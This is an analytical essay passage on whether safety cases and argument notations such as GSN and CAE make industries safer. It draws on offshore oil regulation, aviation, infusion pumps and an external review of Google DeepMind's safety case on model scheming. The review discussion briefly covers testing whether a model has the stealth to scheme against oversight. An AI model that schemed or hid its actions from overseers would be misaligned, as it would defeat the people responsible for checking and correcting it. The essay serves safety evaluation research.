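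Oil companies in both places could buy the same technology, so a fivefold difference is better evidence than a period with few accidents after a reform. But it is evidence about whole systems of regulation, and the North Sea includes Norwegian waters, where a different goal-setting regime applies. A fatality rate also counts deaths from falls and dropped loads, which an argument about explosions would do little to prevent.

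John Crum, an executive at the oil company Apache, said the British system might work because a company that wrote its own plan has no excuse if things go wrong (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety*, 2010). That is a plausible way for a safety case to change behaviour, but the company's responsibility to the regulator comes from the law, and without that law a company can write an equally good plan without having to answer to anyone for it.

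HSE's interim evaluation of the 1992 Regulations studied managers more than accidents. Their answers suggest that the regime changed what companies did. It was too early to look for a change in the rate of rare disasters, because the Regulations had been in force for only about two years. The first safety cases also had faults. The consultancy Risktec, in *Deepwater aftermath*, lists excessive complexity, too much reliance on quantitative risk assessment and too little workforce involvement.

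Critics have used the offshore record just as loosely. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) complained that different definitions of a safety case "seem to be rife", and limited the term to an argument for why a system is safe. But she also wrote that some industries with safety cases and goal-based approaches, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that the published North Sea data did not support this claim.

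If Leveson meant this to count against safety cases as she had defined them, she was making the hopeful inference in reverse, blaming the argument for the record of a whole industry. Offshore work is dangerous because people live on top of pressurized oil and gas. Britain also introduced offshore safety cases in response to a disaster, so a high accident rate may be the reason an industry has safety cases, not a result of them.

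Her other criticism does not depend on accident rates. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. Her example is the Nimrod, and she says the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. This slightly overstates the report's criticism, because Haddon-Cave blamed a badly made safety case and wanted the MoD to keep a reformed version. But her description fits what happened on the Nimrod, and a better notation would not have prevented it.

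In *Lessons from the North Sea*, the American law professor Rena Steinzor (2011) objected to the regime itself, arguing that the United States should not adopt British safety cases, which typically ran to several hundred pages and were confidential. Only company officials, regulators and, in limited circumstances, workers' representatives could see a whole one, so the public had to trust HSE's judgement. AI developers have sometimes been more open than the offshore industry. Google DeepMind published its safety case on scheming, which allowed six people with no official role to criticise it in detail.

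### Faults in real arguments

Research on the arguments themselves is more direct, but the samples are small. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight publicly available safety arguments and selected three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers separately read each argument and marked any reasoning that seemed faulty. They then agreed on a combined list, which counted a fallacy once if both had found it.

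| Safety argument | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Managing European airspace as a single system | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 2 |

GSN's rules allow mistakes in reasoning, and two aviation safety cases contain examples. The case for flying closer together claimed that there was enough direct evidence that the training for flight crews was valid. Three of the four supporting statements said only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which does not show that the training was valid. The airspace case inferred that the whole of European airspace was safe from the safety of each region, without considering what happens when a controller in one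 region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next.

Both reviewers found the waste case, which had no diagrams, the most compelling. The study cannot show that GSN leads to worse reasoning, because the three cases had different subjects and authors, and the two drawn in GSN were preliminary. A single inference, repeated throughout the first case, accounts for 15 of its 29 fallacies. A diagram may also make faulty reasoning easier to spot, so the high counts could reflect an advantage of GSN.

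The two reviewers both marked only 4 of the 29 fallacies in the first case and 4 of the 14 in the second. This was partly because Reviewer A stopped marking a repeated inference after the first few times, but the two also disagreed about which phrases were ambiguous. Drawing the argument had not made its faults obvious, even to readers looking for them. Greenwell and colleagues examined only the form of the arguments, so their counts cannot show whether systems with more fallacies have more accidents.

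A later study, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), cannot show how common weaknesses are in safety arguments, or whether one notation has fewer than another, because it includes only arguments with known weaknesses. The researchers searched two decades of publications and ended up with six such arguments from ten papers. They often found partial assurance cases that mentioned no weaknesses, and left these out. Their seven categories of weakness may still help a reviewer decide what to look for.

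### What practitioners think, and what nobody has measured

NASA funded two broader reviews by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill. The first, *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015), described twelve assurance cases from a range of fields and surveyed methods for evaluating such cases. The second, in 2017, used case studies and expert interviews to examine seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases.

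*When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025) reports mostly favourable verdicts on seven claims about assurance cases, none of which mentions accidents. The claim that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone was found easy to substantiate. They were also thought to organise information better, though their rigour often makes them harder to read. The claim that they make certification more efficient got a "maybe", once an organisation has experience with them. The broadest claim, that assurance cases succeed where they are suitable, was judged well founded "historically and by expert consensus".

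Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that these results rest entirely on published literature and interviews, and that the literature included very little systematic empirical work. Experts who have spent years writing assurance cases may well know whether the work helped them, but they have seldom seen the same project done without an assurance case.

Later interview studies also do not show how common structured notations are in general. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) interviewed nine practitioners. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people, deliberately chosen for their experience of assurance cases. Of these, 17 had used structured notations, 13 had used narrative text, and four had negative views of notations. According to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), GSN is very popular among researchers, while companies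 typically write free text.

The usual claim for GSN is that it helps people understand an argument. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) calls better comprehension the key benefit that companies have experienced. This is testimony from users, reported in part by Kelly, who co-wrote the paper and did much to establish the notation. GSN probably helps only some readers. *Assurance Arguments for the Non-Graphically-Inclined* suggests that diagrams can be difficult for some people and offers two alternatives, one built like a short book and the other like a table.

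A controlled experiment could cheaply test whether GSN helps reviewers. Researchers would give the same argument to two groups, as a diagram to one and as prose to the other, and count the planted errors that each group finds. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers to test whether their list of fallacies helped reviewers, but not whether GSN did. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, the safety researcher Patrick Graydon raised a related doubt about whether translating arguments into formal logic would improve them enough to make up for fewer people being able to read them.

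The more recent *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores whether language models can review assurance cases written in GSN. If they can, reviews will become cheaper, but this would not show that human readers understand GSN better than prose.

The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case is the most detailed recent example of a structured method applied to AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how the six reviewers first read the case without a set method and noted their concerns. They then checked it against CAE's rules, worked out how the model might cause severe harm, and wrote three opposing arguments.

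The method did help the reviewers separate claims that are easy to confuse. They judged that Google DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked expert stealth on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack it in real use. Two of the reviewers also tried to weigh each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found this made them think harder, but the results were not directly useful.

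The reviewers credit the structured method with exposing important problems, and they may be right. But no second team reviewed the case without it, so nobody can tell how many of these problems six experts would have found in three months of ordinary reading. Reviewers can find some of them, such as the missing definition of "severe harm", without a notation.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins outline a study that could provide more evidence. Engineers would justify a piece of aircraft software with a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, or the documents required by the aviation software standard DO-178C. Researchers would measure the engineers' understanding of how the software could contribute to a hazard, then count safety events over five years of operation. Habli and his colleagues expect a clearer argument to matter little for software that performs a familiar function, such as wheel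 braking, and more for software that does something new, such as taxiing an unmanned aircraft autonomously.

They doubt that managers would pay to justify the same system several times, and consider case studies more practical. They also shift between the two meanings of the term. They write that the key question is whether "a safety case regime" is better than the alternatives, not whether safety cases work, yet their proposed study compares three ways of documenting software. That is a question about technique, because a company could try all three under the same regulator.

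The alternatives to safety cases are not much better tested. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, say that little is known about whether the standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" would mean. The lack of evidence for safety cases is therefore no reason to prefer a checklist.

### Regimes with and without notations

If the law and the notation are separate, each should sometimes occur without the other. The table gives a real example of every combination.

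| | No set argument notation | Argument notation or its rules in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety case regime** | British offshore platforms: HSE can refuse a case written entirely in prose | British military aircraft: regulations require a safety case, and most have used GSN |
| **No safety case regime** | Aircraft software under DO-178C | Google DeepMind's scheming case, which outsiders checked against CAE's rules |

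British military aviation is an imperfect example of a safety case regime because the regulator belongs to the same ministry as the operator. According to the regulator's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, a safety case should include an argument about hazards and also cover the aircraft's operating context, compliance with regulations, confidence in the case itself, and the system for managing air safety.

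Aircraft software is the example hardest to reconcile with the view that structured arguments explain why older industries are safe. The computer scientist John Rushby (2016) explained in a talk that DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. Developers must produce evidence for each one, but the standard does not document why meeting all 71 would make the software safe. Rushby said that this "seems to work", because no aircraft incident had resulted from programmers implementing the requirements wrongly, although several had resulted from faults in the requirements themselves.

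This record shows that an industry can achieve very good safety results without writing the argument down. It does not show that arguments are useless, because the industry is mature and its regulators are demanding. The faulty requirements may even be a reason to want arguments, since someone who has to argue that a system is safe should ask whether the requirements are right.

These four examples differ in so many ways that comparing their accident rates would reveal almost nothing about regimes or notations. A fairer comparison would keep the industry and regulator the same and change only the form of the argument.

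The American regulation of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body, came closer to this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new model may go on sale. In guidance published in draft in 2010 and in final form in 2014, the FDA asked manufacturers to organise their safety evidence as an assurance case. The FDA already regulated the pumps, so the guidance added a structured argument to an existing regime.

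The FDA recommends these cases, as *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) says, though some accounts say it requires them. Its guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose another way to meet the law. The FDA had the power to keep a pump off the market long before it asked for safety arguments.

It is still unclear whether the safety arguments made pumps safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little serious research on the net value of safety cases in any industry. Comparing pump failures before and after 2014 would not settle the question, because the guidance also listed types of hazard for manufacturers to address, and a company might have built a better pump just by working through that list. To measure what the argument added, the FDA would have had to give some manufacturers only the list.

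### The case for one broad meaning

Using "safety case" for both the legal document and the argument is defensible. A regulator under a goal-based law has to decide whether a company has met the goal, and cannot do so without reasoning that it can inspect. On this view, the regime exists to obtain the argument, so the two should not be separated.

Goal-based regimes need safety arguments, but not all regulation does, as aircraft software shows. Even where a regime needs arguments, they might not achieve much without it, just as evidence used in a trial cannot send anyone to prison if it is only published on a website.

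A defender could also argue that GSN and CAE only make explicit what regulators were already asking for. Nuclear power offers good evidence for this, since Bishop and Bloomfield found that an existing safety case for a reactor vessel fitted their structure. The notations therefore have a fair claim to describe how good safety cases work. But if engineers were already reasoning well in prose, the nuclear safety record from before the notations should be credited to that reasoning and to the regulator, and the notations should be credited only with whatever they added later. The notations also fit offshore safety cases less closely, since much of the document describes the installation and how the company manages it.

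The last defence is that the meanings of words often broaden over time. "Vaccine" originally referred to material from cowpox, which protected people against smallpox, and doctors now use it for protection against many other diseases without confusing anyone. "Safety case" could broaden in the same way, and Leveson's complaint in 2011 suggests that it already had, long before AI researchers took up the term.

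Writers on AI can call a voluntary argument a safety case, as long as they don't credit it with the safety record of documents that a regulator could refuse. Similarly, the success of the smallpox vaccine is not evidence that a new influenza vaccine works, even though both are vaccines.

### What carries over to AI

Separating the safety record of safety case regimes from that of argument notations does not undermine the claim that an explicit argument helps people find gaps in a company's reasoning. The review of Google DeepMind's case gives that claim some support. There is better evidence for having a clear argument and capable critics than for using any particular notation. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, argues that improving the process of making a safety case will help more than new notations and tools. He works at York, where GSN began, so he is not an outsider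 prejudiced against diagrams.

It is less certain whether the work is worth its cost. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that money spent on a safety case is usually taken from some other safety activity. Feakins and colleagues report a similar objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. This is a good answer if the company starts the case early, but Greenblatt's objection is much stronger if the company writes it just before release.

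The offshore record supports the proposal that governments should let a regulator refuse an AI developer's safety case, but only in combination with inspectors, a duty to follow the accepted case, and protection for workers who report problems. Nobody knows which of these mattered most, so lawmakers who wanted to rely on that record would have to copy them all.

The evidence does not support the claim that AI companies will become as safe as nuclear or offshore operators by writing the same kind of document. There is also no good evidence that using GSN or CAE instead of clear prose reduces accidents.

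The Google DeepMind review shows what a company can leave out when nobody has to accept its safety case. The reviewers had no model of the system or its surroundings, no full analysis of how harm might occur, and no account of how rigorous the case needed to be. They spent part of their four person-months trying to fill these gaps. They write that if they had been working closely with the company, they could have quickly rejected the case for problems they found very early and asked for what was missing. HSE's assessors could have done that with an offshore safety case, and the platform could not have started operating until they accepted the case.
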